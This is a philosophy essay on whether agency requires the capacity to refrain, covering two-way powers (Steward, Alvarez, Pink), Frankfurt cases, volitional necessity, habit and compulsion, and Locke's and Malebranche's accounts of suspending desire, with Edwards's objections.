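The test that excludes radium also raises a problem about agents. Water passes it because adding salt reliably triggers the dissolving. If something could trigger a person's standing up just as reliably, her power to stand up would look one-way, but if nothing could, she would begin to resemble the radium. Presumably people are somewhere in between, since someone who has a good reason to stand up probably will, though she need not. A defender of Steward's view then has to explain why the remaining uncertainty reflects a power of hers and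 not just chance, as with radium. Alvarez responds to a similar worry by saying that what our motives don't necessitate need not be a matter of chance and may instead be a matter of choice. Steward needs that distinction, but stating it doesn't explain how choice differs from chance.

### The compatibilist version

A compatibilist can avoid these problems with a more modest two-way power. Abilities can be more or less general. A pianist on a train can play the piano in the sense that she knows how to. At home at her piano, she can play in a more specific sense, because she also has the opportunity. If determinism is true, then given a description of everything about her and her past, down to the state of each brain cell, she can do only what she actually does.

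Compatibilists answer that nobody needs the power to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. The pianist has the power to play or not as long as she has the ability and the opportunity for both. *Introduction* lists Alvarez and Frost among those who have explored compatibilist views of two-way powers, and Steward, E. J. Lowe and Thomas Pink among the incompatibilists.

The compatibilist must decide which facts to include when describing an agent's situation. If a guard is asleep at the gate, the description must include his sleep, because otherwise he would count as having the power to challenge a thief. But if it also includes the exact strength of all his desires, determinism may again leave him with only one option. The natural solution is to include the facts that determine whether a person has an ability or opportunity, and leave out those that lead him to use it. Alvarez relies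 on this distinction when she argues that although someone with no motive to refrain would not refrain, it doesn't follow that she could not.

Alvarez rejects compatibilist accounts that make a person's ability to act otherwise conditional, for instance on her wanting to. She objects that the ability would then depend on factors outside the person's control, and that it would be a one-way power, which operates as soon as its condition is met. Other compatibilists, including Kenny, attach no such condition and hold that incompatibilists confuse two kinds of possibility. Even if earlier conditions and the laws of nature leave only one course of events physically possible, they say, the agent's abilities and opportunities can still leave more than one open to her. Alvarez doesn't choose between this reply and the bolder one, that determinism is false.

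The refraining claim seems to require only the modest power, since none of the conditions for refraining mentions the whole of a person's past. Steward would find the modest power insufficient. On her view, general powers to stand and to sit cannot replace the ability to do either one at this very moment, with everything else as it is.

### Contingency of determination

Incompatibilists still have to explain how a person can determine something that was not already determined. Pink (2019), in *Freedom, Power and Causation*, attributes to Hume the objection that such freedom would be indistinguishable from chance. Pink thinks this objection rests on Thomas Hobbes's assumption that the only power in nature is that of ordinary causes, such as a stone's power to break a window. Anyone who assumes this will naturally conclude that whatever ordinary causes don't determine happens by chance.

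Pink replies that we already recognize other kinds of power. A creditor who says "I release you" determines that the debtor no longer owes her anything. Under the rules that govern debts, saying these words is releasing him, so they don't cause the release in the way that the stone causes the break. Pink's other examples include the force of a good argument, which can lead someone to believe a mathematical truth although neither the truth nor its justification is an event in space and time. He grants that such examples concern our concept of power, and that causal powers may be the only real ones. But if the idea of a non-causal power makes sense, freedom might be such a power.

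A feature that Pink calls "contingency of determination" would set freedom apart from ordinary causation. A free agent may have the power to produce an outcome, along with everything she needs to use it successfully, and still not use it. If she does use it, she determines the outcome, so it isn't a matter of chance. No ordinary cause works like this, because it either guarantees its effect, which leaves nothing open, or only makes the effect more likely, which doesn't determine it.

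Vanessa Carr's *Are Two-Way Powers Causal Powers?*, which PhilPeople dates to 2025, agrees that no causal power could determine an outcome while leaving it contingent, but argues that no other power could either, because the notion is incoherent. On Carr's account, to determine an outcome is to make it necessary. If all the features an agent has just before she acts make the outcome necessary, it isn't contingent. If they don't, then she, as she was at that moment, did not determine it. Calling the determination non-causal doesn't help, since the conflict is between necessity and contingency.

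According to *Introduction*, Carr himself proposes that an action determines its result. If a woman raises her arm, her arm must go up, because its going up is part of her raising it, or constitutes it, or is the same event. This determination isn't contingent, and it isn't causal, since the arm's going up is not a separate effect of her raising it. It also doesn't imply determinism, because the action determines the result and nothing earlier has to.

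The proposal is coherent, but it does little to answer the complaint that Pink finds in Hume. Whether she would raise her arm at all looked like chance, and Carr explains only why the arm goes up if she raises it. Pink could also say that the creditor determined the debtor's release even though nothing about her that morning made it necessary that she would speak. Carr could answer that it was her speaking that determined the release. They would then disagree about whether a person can determine anything beyond what her actions determine, which the creditor example doesn't settle.

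### Keeping the concept without the special power

Buckareff thinks philosophers can keep the concept of a two-way power without supposing that an irreducible power in nature corresponds to it. He assumes the concept may be indispensable for describing how people making a decision represent themselves as able to select any of several options. But he has two worries about theories on which such an irreducible power exists.

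His first worry is that they keep us from adequately explaining people's actions by their reasons. Medieval philosophers argued over a related problem. Suppose Peter deliberates about whether to deny Christ and concludes, out of fear, that denying him would be best. Intellectualists held that Peter must then choose to deny him. Voluntarists such as John Duns Scotus held that he could still choose not to, or make no choice at all. Steward's two-way power is closer to Scotus's view, since the conditions she holds fixed include whatever Peter has concluded. But if Peter could have reached the same conclusion for the same reasons and then stayed loyal, his reasons don't seem to explain why he denied Christ instead.

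One response comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian August Crusius, who, as Sonja Schierbaum reads him, held that reasons are necessary for a choice but not sufficient without the agent's "active embrace" of one option. This works well for choices between equally good options, where reasons can't explain why the agent chose one over the other anyway, but less well when one option is clearly better and the agent embraces the worse one.

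Buckareff's second worry is metaphysical. Most of the recent defenders of two-way powers take them to be strongly emergent, meaning that they go beyond the powers a person has because of her parts and their arrangement. Buckareff argues that this commits these defenders to substance dualism, the view that minds are things distinct from bodies. Steward is unlikely to welcome that conclusion, since she thinks two-way powers evolved and that people share them with many other animals. She suggests that life may have brought a new kind of power into the world, as it has brought many other new things.

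Instead of an emergent power, Buckareff proposes what George Molnar called a derivative power, one that a complex thing has because of the powers of its parts and the way they fit together. A clock's power to keep time is plausibly derivative, since it comes from the spring and the gears. If a person's power to answer or keep quiet is also derivative, it may well be real, but it consists entirely of many one-way powers working together.

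A derivative power of this sort could hardly be the one Steward describes, because if every part of a person must do what it does under given conditions, so must the whole person. Buckareff allows that some one-way powers operate without a trigger, as when strontium-90 decays. But if something like that happened in the woman's brain and led her to stay silent, then by Steward's later reasoning about radium it would give her no power to speak or not. The compatibilist's more general power could be derivative, because it requires only that she have the ability and the opportunity both to speak and to stay silent, and her parts could supply the ability.

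Buckareff also doubts that the concept of a two-way power has as wide a use as Alvarez and Steward suppose. He thinks the clearest examples are decisions between options, where someone has to resolve an uncertainty about what to do. Much intentional action involves no such uncertainty, and it isn't obvious that we need the concept to understand it. This doubt threatens the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain, whatever two-way powers consist of. Even if nobody could decide without a two-way power, there might still be agents who act and never decide.

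## Actions that could not have been withheld

A single action that its agent could not have held back may or may not refute the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain, depending on what exactly the agent lacked. A woman who normally keeps her temper may be unable to keep it at the end of a terrible day. A smoker may be able to turn down food, drink and quarrels, but never a cigarette. And there could be a creature unable to hold back anything at all.

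The woman's case is a problem only for the claim that an agent must be able to withhold each action at the time of acting. Steward holds something close to this, since she thinks that every action is one its agent need not have performed. The smoker's case is a problem for that claim and also for the claim that an agent must be able to withhold every kind of act it performs. Neither case affects the weakest claim, that an agent must be able to refrain from something. Only a creature that acts but can never refrain would refute that claim.

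### The hidden intervener

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action he could not have avoided. His first examples involve threats. Suppose Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have made him give in, but he acts only on his original decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

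One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If a twitch in Jones's face shows that he is going to decide on something else, Black will manipulate his brain so that he decides and acts as Black wishes. But Jones's face doesn't twitch. He does what Black wants for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is fully responsible, although he had no alternative.

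Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, but the case also seems to be one in which somebody acts and could not have held back. Steward (2021), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, denies this. In her version, Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton. If Black had stepped in, she argues, Jones's brain and body would have gone through the motions of voting, but Black would have been the source of what happened and Jones would not have acted. On her view, then, Jones had an alternative, because he could have left his power to act unused. Steward thinks that being the source of an action always involves this much leeway. Alvarez also denies that causing an event in someone's brain could amount to causing him to decide, and Buckareff (2025) defends the claim in his title, *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*.

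Frankfurt tried to head off such replies by letting his opponents choose Black's method. But if Black threatens Jones, Jones acts and could have defied him, and if Black takes over his brain, Jones can't resist but doesn't seem to act either. The example needs a method that leaves Jones both acting and unable to resist. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci considers a case in which Black tampers with Jones's brain only at the moment of decision, then leaves him to carry out a complicated killing. If Jones could still call off the killing, he could have refrained from it. But in Steward's version, Black also ensures that the intention lasts until the killing is done. She would then have to say that a man who stalks his victim, takes aim and adjusts for the wind is not acting, which is hard to believe.

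John Martin Fischer raises a different objection, that an involuntary twitch or blush seems too slight an alternative to explain why Jones is responsible. Steward answers that Fischer is thinking about fairness, because it seems unfair to blame someone who had no way to avoid blame, and being able to blush doesn't give Jones a way to avoid it. The leeway she has in mind matters instead because without it Jones would not have done anything he could be blamed for.

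Steward also concedes that Jones may not have been able to choose freely to refrain, because Black could have stepped in before Jones made any such choice. Refraining means leaving something undone by choice, so on her own account Jones could have failed to act but perhaps could not have refrained. If so, Frankfurt's case refutes the claim that an agent must be able to refrain from each thing it does, but it leaves Steward's two-way power intact. It doesn't refute the more modest claims either, because Black takes away Jones's opportunity to hold back but not his ability, much as a locked door takes away an opportunity to leave.

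### "I can do no other"

Martin Luther supposedly told the Diet of Worms, "Here I stand, I can do no other." In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez notes that witnesses recorded no such words. They reported him saying that he could not and would not recant, because it was neither safe nor right to go against conscience. She thinks he was able to recant and chose not to. Similarly, a relative who says she can't put you up for the night usually means that she could but has chosen not to.

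Bernard Williams took such remarks more literally. In *Practical necessity* (1981), he observed that someone deliberating in an everyday situation may conclude that he must do something, and that this "must" is related to the one that governs Kant's moral agent and the heroes of Sophocles. Roman Altshuler, in a chapter of Perry and Herrera's *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2013), explains Williams's distinction between moral and psychological incapacities. Someone who is too squeamish to eat a certain dish would fail if he tried, and he can plan around this as he would around a broken leg. Someone who is morally incapable of defrauding a friend won't try. He concludes "I can't" by deliberating, and may discover only then that he can't do it. According to Williams, this is a real incapacity because the person can't shed it at will.

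Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, similarly says that we can't start or stop loving someone merely by choosing to, and that once we love someone, the fact that an action would help them becomes an especially compelling reason to do it. A *Book Review* of his earlier essays adds that a person under such a necessity may regard it as her own will, and typically doesn't feel that something has overcome her will.

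Cases like these are awkward for the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain, because the people in them don't look like defective agents. If anything, a man who cannot betray his friend reveals more of his character by staying loyal than by choosing a dessert.

One of Alvarez's two replies is that if someone really is incapable of betrayal, then his not betraying anyone is no more an instance of agency than not speaking Dutch is for someone who never learned it. But the comparison misses what interested Williams, because a person can discover that he is incapable of betrayal by considering what he owes to a friend, and nobody discovers that he can't speak Dutch that way.

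Alvarez's other reply is better. A mother rushes into a burning house to save her children, and it seems that she couldn't have stayed outside. But if someone had told her that going in would make the children more likely to die, she would have stayed outside, however strongly she felt drawn to go in. Alvarez concludes that the mother had the ability and the opportunity to hold back, and lacked only a motive. An opponent may reply that, given what the mother believed, she couldn't have acquired that motive. Alvarez insists that even this shows only what the mother would have done, not what she could have done.

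For a compatibilist about refraining, that may be enough. Steward can't use this reply, because her view requires that the agent have the power to refrain with her motives exactly as they are. Steward grants that a volitional necessity can make it inconceivable that an agent won't do a certain kind of thing, perhaps even at a precise time and in a precise way. But she thinks the agent's exercise of the power by which she ensures that it happens is still optional. Steward doesn't mean merely that the mother could have run a little faster or started with the other foot, and she admits that she finds the point hard to formulate. If the mother can't withhold running into the house, it is hard to see what else she could withhold.

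### Skill and habit

Other actions may happen too fast to be withheld. Hubert Dreyfus argued in his 2005 lecture *Overcoming the Myth of the Mental* that experts absorbed in what they are doing respond directly to their situation, without considering reasons. A grandmaster playing lightning chess has a few seconds for each move and sees at once what to play. John McDowell replied in *What Myth?* (2007) that an action can be rational even if the agent doesn't step back to reflect on it. A person who leaps to catch a frisbee, unlike a dog that catches it just as well, can say why she did it, even if her answer is only that she felt like it.

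Dreyfus responded with the case of Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who could no longer throw reliably to first base after he began to think about how he was throwing. Dreyfus took this to show that reflection replaces skilled action with something worse. He may be right, but the case doesn't show that Knoblauch had been unable to hold on to the ball when he was throwing well. Dreyfus also didn't deny that experts can step back. He and McDowell disagreed about whether this ability plays any part in what experts do while absorbed, but the claim that agents must be able to deliberate requires only that agents have the ability.

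Laboratory work on stopping suggests that people cannot call off a fast movement once it is far enough along. A batter who has reached that point cannot withhold the swing, but he could have done so a fraction of a second earlier, and he can let other pitches go by. This case counts only against a very demanding version of the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain, under which an agent must be able to withhold an action until the very end.

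Felletti argues in a dissertation that a person's intentions don't cause her habitual actions. On this account, a habit is a disposition, formed by repetition, to act a certain way in certain situations, and being in such a situation triggers the action. Part of the evidence comes from slips and from habits that conflict with the agent's motives. For example, someone who has moved house may find herself driving to her old address.

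The absent-minded driver is more of a problem for the standard theory, which explains the drive by the mental states that cause it, than for the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain. She could have turned around at any junction if she had noticed where she was going. Because she didn't notice, turning around didn't occur to her, so in one sense she couldn't refrain at that moment. But this was a failure of attention, and she still had the ability to refrain from taking that route.

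### Acting from emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse's *Arational Actions* (1991) is about things people do intentionally but for no further reason. A woman in a rage gouges out the eyes in a photograph of someone she hates. A widower rolls in his dead wife's clothes. Other people throw down a tin opener that won't work, or jump for joy. The woman needn't believe that damaging the photograph will hurt her enemy or make her feel better. She wouldn't have done it if she hadn't been in the grip of hatred, and Hursthouse thinks nothing explains the action better than this fact.

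Hursthouse was arguing against the standard theory that an intentional action requires a suitable belief as well as a desire. Her examples also show that people can act intentionally without having weighed anything, but not that people in the grip of an emotion are unable to stop. The person with the hated woman's photograph, for example, would probably drop it if that woman walked into the room.

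Some emotional behavior seems harder to control. Alvarez places smiling and cowering on a continuum that runs from movements such as the knee jerk, which she attributes to systems within the person, to movements that a person can bring on, suppress or modify, such as a smile meant to reassure. On her account, an involuntary grin is a person's own action only to the extent that the person can control it. This is plausible for grins, but it isn't independent support for the refraining claim, because Alvarez sorts the cases by the person's control over whether the movement happens. Someone who thinks that the widower acts even if grief has left him no choice will sort them differently.

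### Compulsion

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes a willing addict, whose desire for a drug will move him to take it whatever else he wants. He is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would do what he could to restore it. Frankfurt held that this addict is not free to have a different will, but that he takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it. As Greenspan explains, Frankfurt thought that responsibility depends on free action rather than free will, and that acting freely only involves doing what one wants. The unwilling addict, by contrast, hates his craving, which moves him against his will. Scanlon describes him as not responsible for taking the drug and as suffering from a kind of internal unfreedom.

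The willing addict is a harder case for Steward than Jones is. Black would have taken over only if Jones had been about to decide differently, so Steward could say that in that case Jones would not have acted. The addict has no such intervener. The same craving both moves him and makes him unable to abstain, yet he seems to act. Even the unwilling addict seems to act when he finds a dealer, counts out his money and prepares the dose.

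Alvarez questions whether any actual craving is irresistible. We can measure a person's power to resist a desire only by whether he resists it. Some long-term addicts quit abruptly. People with compulsions often plan carefully and stop when circumstances require it, and therapists treat them by having them practice holding back, which they couldn't begin to do if they had no ability to hold back. These facts are good evidence that many people who say they can't stop could, with great difficulty, but they don't show that an irresistible craving is impossible. If someone had such a craving and satisfied it as resourcefully as addicts often do, he would be an agent who could not withhold a certain kind of act. The claim about kinds would then be false, but the most modest claim would not be, since he could presumably still refrain from many other things.

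Some patients with frontal lobe damage lose control more broadly. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described "utilization behavior" in such patients. When he put everyday objects in front of them, they picked them up and used them without being asked. A patient given a glass and a jug of water would pour himself a drink. One patient already wearing glasses put a second pair over them when Lhermitte offered it, and then a third.

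These patients may have been able to refrain. Some of them explained that they thought they were supposed to use the objects because the doctor had held them out. If so, they may have been cooperating with what they took to be a test. Tim Shallice and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation in 1989, and found a patient who used objects that happened to be lying nearby while he was doing unrelated tasks. Cooperation is less likely to explain his behavior, but it doesn't follow that he could never hold back from anything.

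Suppose, though, that a patient had entirely lost the capacity to refrain. It would still be hard to say that nothing he did was an action. Pouring water from a jug is much more complicated than a knee jerk. He has to tilt the jug further as it empties, keep it over the glass and stop before the glass overflows. Stopping in time is part of pouring well, and he might do it even if he could not have refrained from pouring.

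### The spider's legs

Frankfurt's own theory of action fits such a patient well. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he proposed that a movement is an action when the agent guides it as it happens, whatever caused it. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and do nothing to change them. The car still moves under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene.

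People aren't the only creatures that guide their movements. A spider walking across its web is doing something, whereas a spider that somebody drags across the web by its legs is not. In *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, a set of lecture notes, Frankfurt's argument from spiders goes roughly as follows:

1. There is a difference in a spider's life between acting and merely being moved.
2. It is the same difference as in a person's life.
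3. Spiders don't have intentions and don't deliberate.
4. So intention and deliberation can't be what makes the difference in a person's life.

An opponent of the refraining claim can replace the third line with "Spiders can't refrain." If that is true and spiders still act, then agency doesn't require the capacity to refrain, even in the most modest sense. The other cases don't show this, because each involves someone who can hold back at other times or from other things, or who at least hasn't clearly lost the ability altogether.

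All three premises are open to question. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, and we can be no surer that they are unable to refrain. The lecture notes on Frankfurt's argument suggest that its second premise is the weakest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action and places the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider below intentional action. A defender of the refraining claim could limit it to the higher levels, but then it would no longer be a claim about agency as such, and spiders would count as agents.

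Di Nucci's argument that guidance requires being able to intervene could help the defender. If Black took over Jones's brain, Jones could not prevent, regulate, adjust or inhibit what his body did, so on Frankfurt's 1978 theory he would not be acting. But Frankfurt's 1969 argument depended on Jones acting in that case too. If Di Nucci is right, Frankfurt's theory of action undermines his most famous example, and guidance may include the capacity to refrain.

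The coasting driver has the capacity to refrain, because he can brake. But Frankfurt's definition of purposive behavior requires a readiness to compensate for whatever would otherwise throw the behavior off course, not a capacity to refrain. If a strand of the web gives way, the spider shifts its weight and keeps walking. Something could make such adjustments without being able to stop walking. Frankfurt later described how an insect escapes someone who is trying to swat it, continually adjusting its movements without deliberating. His description doesn't imply that the insect could have stayed where it was.

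Kelley argues in *A Control Theory of Action* that action doesn't require even guidance. A leopard can adjust its movements throughout a hunt, but a frog can't correct its aim once it shoots out its tongue at a fly. Kelley still counts the strike as an action because the frog controls it in a broader sense, and treats guidance and two-way powers as features of particular forms of action. The frog example alone doesn't refute the claim that agency requires the capacity to refrain, since the frog may have been able not to strike, even if it couldn't stop once it had started. But if Kelley is right, an agent needs some control over its movements, and the ability to withhold them is only one form of control.

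The view that guidance is enough for agency has trouble with bodily movements that are guided but aren't actions. A person's pupils widen to keep her vision clear as the light fades, but she isn't doing anything. Frankfurt's answer was that a mechanism in her body guides her pupils and that she does not. Without an account of when guidance belongs to the agent, this only labels the difference. The refraining claim suggests that guidance is hers when she can hold the movement back, since she can hold her hand still but can't stop her pupils from widening. That can't be the whole account, because she can also hold her breath, and ordinary breathing hardly seems to be something she does. It also leaves the spider's walk in doubt until we know whether a spider can stay put by choice. Someone who thinks guidance is enough therefore has to explain, without appealing to the capacity to refrain,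 why the spider moves its own legs while a person doesn't widen her own pupils.

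## Suspending desire in order to deliberate

People can notice that they want something and put off acting on the desire while they consider whether the thing is worth having. John Locke called this suspending a desire, and he described the power to do it as the source of all liberty.

Refraining from an act requires deciding against it, so someone who suspends a desire while he deliberates hasn't yet refrained. The undecided bidder at the auction, for example, suspended his desire to bid but didn't refrain from bidding.

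### Why Locke needed suspension

In the first edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke held that the will always follows whatever appears to be the greater good, meaning more pleasure or less pain. In 1692 he asked his friend William Molyneux for comments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molyneux replied that this seemed to trace every sin to a mistake of the understanding, and that it was harsh to say a man will be damned because he understands no better than he does. Someone who underrates the joys of heaven, or who thinks bloodletting will ease his gout, may simply have his facts wrong.

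In the second edition of 1694, Locke changed his view and held that uneasiness moves the will. By uneasiness he meant any bodily pain or disquiet of mind, including the discomfort of lacking something one wants. On this view, people can choose badly without being mistaken about what is good. His example is a drunkard who sees that he is ruining his health and finances, and agrees that these matter more than drink. But when he misses his companions and his usual drink, that uneasiness takes him to the tavern, because the thought of his health doesn't make him uneasy enough to stay at home.

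This answered only half of Molyneux's worry. People mostly don't choose how uneasy they feel, so it seems just as harsh to punish the drunkard for his thirst as for his ignorance. Locke's solution was that the most pressing uneasiness only "ordinarily" determines the will. He thought that in most cases the mind can keep a desire from determining the will while it examines the object of the desire and weighs it against others. The drunkard deserves blame because he could have done this before going to the tavern but didn't.

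On Locke's theory, only uneasiness can move the will, so examination has to work by changing how uneasy a person is, not by letting reason overrule desire directly. Walsh describes the mechanism in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*: someone who isn't sure that a present good is a true good suspends her desire for it and examines it. If she concludes that she should give it up for something more distant, her uneasiness for it diminishes, and some other uneasiness moves her instead. Locke added that practice and habit can help where thinking isn't enough.

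Locke may have been too confident about what the drunkard would conclude. Rickless (2023) points out in *Locke on Free Will and Epistemic Responsibility* that one more evening at the tavern will probably do the man little harm beyond a headache. If he carefully examined that evening alone, he might well decide to go.

### Where suspension is unavailable

Locke allowed for exceptions. A man on the rack can't set his pain aside to think about other things, and Locke thought violent love or an impatient desire for revenge can be just as ungovernable.

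More surprisingly, Locke thought that we can't suspend our choice about most of what we do while awake. Suppose someone proposes to a man out walking that he stop. The man will either stop or keep going, and Locke argued that he will do whichever he does because he wills it, so he can't avoid willing one or the other. He can avoid it only with other kinds of action, such as a walk proposed for tomorrow.

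The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that something may not happen even though nobody decided against it. He gave the example of judges in ancient Athens who couldn't settle a case and adjourned it for a hundred years. Locke's walker supports Locke better than the judges do, because walking takes continual effort. But even the walker might wonder whether to stop and find that he has gone another half mile without deciding.

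Locke's walker can't suspend his choice, but he can refrain from walking further by stopping. So even on Locke's account, people can refrain in many cases where they can't suspend their choice.

### Does an agent need the power to suspend?

Matthew Stuart reads Locke as holding that agency requires an ability to deliberate and hold back, so that a being without the power to suspend its desires would not be an agent at all. Leisinger (2021) disagrees in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*. Locke seems to have counted as an agent anything with the power to bring about a change, and his examples include fire, which can melt gold. Scholars dispute how seriously he meant that example, but he clearly thought that animals can move themselves, and presumably many of them can't suspend their desires.

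Leisinger thinks that Locke made suspension a condition of liberty, not of agency. Suppose a kleptomaniac takes a necklace. She would have left it alone if she had willed to, but she couldn't suspend the desire that made her will to take it. According to Leisinger, Locke would deny that she was free, because she couldn't bring her reason to bear on what she did. Rickless thinks Locke would call her free, but would add that this freedom isn't much use to her. Viljanen (2024), in *Locke on Freedom, Moral Agency, and the Space of Reasons*, holds that freedom lies in the deliberation itself and that suspension only gives us access to it.

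Leisinger also concedes that God, the angels and a perfectly wise human being would not need to suspend their desires, because their desires would already agree with reason. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to base a general account of agency on Locke. If suspension is a remedy for unreliable desires, a being with reliable desires could be an excellent agent without it.

### Malebranche's version

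The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had introduced a similar power in the 1677 edition of his *Search after Truth*. His example is a person who hopes for some honor. As Walsh and Lennon (2019), in *Absential Suspension*, explain it, the process has these steps:

1. She sees the honor as something good, meaning that it promises her pleasure.
2. Her will moves toward it at once, because God continually pushes the will toward good in general.
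3. The honor is a limited good. Only God, who contains all good, could satisfy her will completely, so the push isn't used up.
4. She therefore doesn't have to settle for the honor. She can suspend her judgment that it deserves her love.
5. While she does so, she can think of other goods and compare the honor with them, and finally with God.
6. If all goes well, she ends by loving each thing only as much as it deserves.

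If she consents to the honor instead, she rests with it and looks no further. Malebranche believed that God is the only real cause, so he had to say that she produces nothing real whether she consents or suspends. He still held her morally responsible for both.

Malebranche's theology explains why a desire doesn't just carry a person along with it, a question Locke's account leaves open. For Malebranche, every desire for a limited good leaves a person partly unsatisfied, and the dissatisfaction leads her to look further. Someone who rejects the theology could point out that people want many different things and that one of them rarely satisfies all their wants. This explanation is weaker, because a person completely absorbed in one desire may feel no such dissatisfaction, and she is the one who most needs to stop and think.

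Walsh and Lennon think Locke almost certainly found the idea in Malebranche, whom he had begun to read by 1677. Viljanen suggests another likely source, Bishop John Bramhall, who had defended free will against Thomas Hobbes.

### Edwards's four objections

The New England theologian Jonathan Edwards, in *Freedom of the Will* (1754), was arguing against people who thought that a free choice must come from a will with no prior bias toward either side. He expected some of them to retreat to a more modest position, on which a person is free because she can suspend her choice until she has had time to deliberate. He thought that this didn't help, for four reasons:

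- Suspending is itself an act of will. A person who suspends a choice does so because she chooses to, on some consideration. And if suspending is how the will exercises its freedom, it must be something that the will does.
- If freedom consists in the power to suspend, then she suspends freely only if she could have suspended that act too, while she considered whether to suspend. The same is true of the further suspension, and so on without end.
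- Nobody can put off deciding whether to suspend, because putting it off is already suspending. While she considers whether to wait, she is waiting.
- The proposal changes the subject. The question was what makes a particular choice free, and the answer concerns a different act that came before it.

The main problem with the endless series is that it never explains what freedom is. If an act is free only because of a power over some further act, that further act's freedom needs the same explanation. Needing infinitely many powers to suspend is less of a problem, because a free person never has to use them all, just as someone who can add one to any number doesn't have to count forever.

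Rickless's version of the regress concerns blame and is harder to dismiss. Suppose a man is at fault for getting drunk only because he was at fault for not suspending his desire to drink. He presumably also had a desire not to suspend it. If he was at fault for not suspending the first desire only because he was at fault for not suspending the second, and so on, he must have failed to suspend infinitely many desires in a finite time.

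Edwards's point about putting off the decision fits badly with his claim that suspending is always an act of will. If a person still considering whether to wait is already waiting, it seems she can wait without having decided to. Edwards could reply that she must at least have chosen to consider the question. But people often consider questions they never chose to consider.

He is right that the proposal changes the subject if it is supposed to explain what makes every choice free. But Locke mainly wanted to explain blame, and we sometimes blame people for what they can no longer help because of what they did earlier. For example, we blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time because he chose to drink before driving. This defense works only if the earlier choice was free, so Locke would still have to explain what made it free.

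Most of this does not affect the refraining claim, which concerns agency rather than freedom. If suspending a desire is an action, the refraining claim implies that a person who does it must be able to refrain from it, but that requires only that she be able to act without pausing. The deliberation claim also avoids a regress, as long as it requires only the ability to deliberate. If it required deliberation before every act, and deliberating is itself an act, each deliberation would require an earlier one and nobody could ever begin.

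### What holds a desire back?

Leibniz raised a more practical difficulty in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a point-by-point reply to Locke. He argued that it takes a contrary inclination to stop a desire strong enough to move us, and that we must already have this inclination, since we can't produce one just because we need it. We can also turn our minds to something else, but a person in the grip of a passion is unlikely to manage this unless she has prepared herself.

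Walsh finds a similar problem within Locke's own theory. If only uneasiness can move the will, and suspending a desire is an act of will, then the drunkard has to feel uneasy about acting on his desire before he can suspend it. But Locke says that people become uneasy about the right things by examining them, which they can do only after suspending their desires. So it seems that the drunkard can't do either until he has done the other.

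This problem arises for anyone who thinks both that people are moved only by what they already want and that they can stop to reconsider what they want. Unlike Edwards's regress, it doesn't depend on any view about what freedom is.

### Reasoning badly during the pause

Rickless argues that even if people can suspend their desires whenever they should, Locke still faces a regress, because a person also has to use the pause well. He imagines a philosopher named Sally who has two job offers, one from the small, isolated college where she was a student and one from a large university in a cosmopolitan city. She is fond of the college, but she doesn't accept its offer on impulse. She learns that its endowment has suffered a loss, though not a catastrophic one. She hears that the philosophers there are unhappy, then learns from talking to them that their unhappiness will probably pass. Her conversations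 with people at the university are pleasant but short. She then stops investigating and accepts the college's offer.

Sally seems to have done what Locke asked. But her fondness for the college may have led her to stop deliberating just when the evidence looked good enough for the choice she already wanted to make. Perhaps she should first have suspended her desire to stop and investigated whether her fondness was affecting it, for example by asking her friends or her therapist. But she would then have had to decide when to stop asking them, and her fondness could have influenced that decision and any later one about when to stop.

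Rickless concludes that Locke faces a dilemma about how much investigation to require. If any investigation is enough, however short, Locke excuses people who investigate badly. If people must check each decision to stop investigating before they make it, he asks for something impossible. Locke says that we should examine a matter as far as its weight requires, but Rickless answers that nobody has a measure of how far that is.

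I think Locke can escape the impossible demand by distinguishing between meeting a standard and checking that one has met it, a distinction that Rickless passes over.

A driver can keep to a safe speed without having just looked at the dial. Similarly, Sally may do her duty if she stops for good reasons, and fail in it if she stops out of fondness for the college, without having to investigate her motives at every stage. This ends the regress, but she may be unable to tell which she has done, and pausing doesn't protect her from a desire that also influences how she uses the pause.

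### Suspension as an absence

One way to answer Edwards is to deny that suspending desire is an act of will. Walsh and Lennon argue that for both Malebranche and Locke it is the absence of one. A person deliberating about what to do hasn't yet willed anything, and they think her deliberating and her suspending are the same state described in two ways. She may act to help herself deliberate, for example by gathering information. But when she compares two options and sees that one is better, she doesn't will this, just as she doesn't will the color of something she is looking at.

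They contrast this with Buridan's ass, the donkey in the puzzle that stands between two identical stacks of hay and moves toward neither. The donkey's will, if it has one, is pulling it both ways the whole time, and it would rush to one stack if somebody removed the other. In suspension as they understand it, nothing is yet pulling the will into action.

If suspending a desire is the absence of an act, Edwards's regress can't start, because there is no act of suspending that must itself be free. Malebranche can also hold that we suspend our desires ourselves and that God alone causes everything real, since an absence is nothing real.

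The proposal has some problems as an interpretation of Locke. Rickless notes that Locke wrote of stopping, hindering and holding back desires, all of which normally take effort. Locke also remarked that a man who can govern his passions in front of a prince can do so when he is alone, "if he will". Walsh supports the passive reading by observing that Locke's other uses of "source" almost always refer to sensation and reflection, which are passive powers that make knowledge possible. That evidence seems weaker than the remark about the prince.

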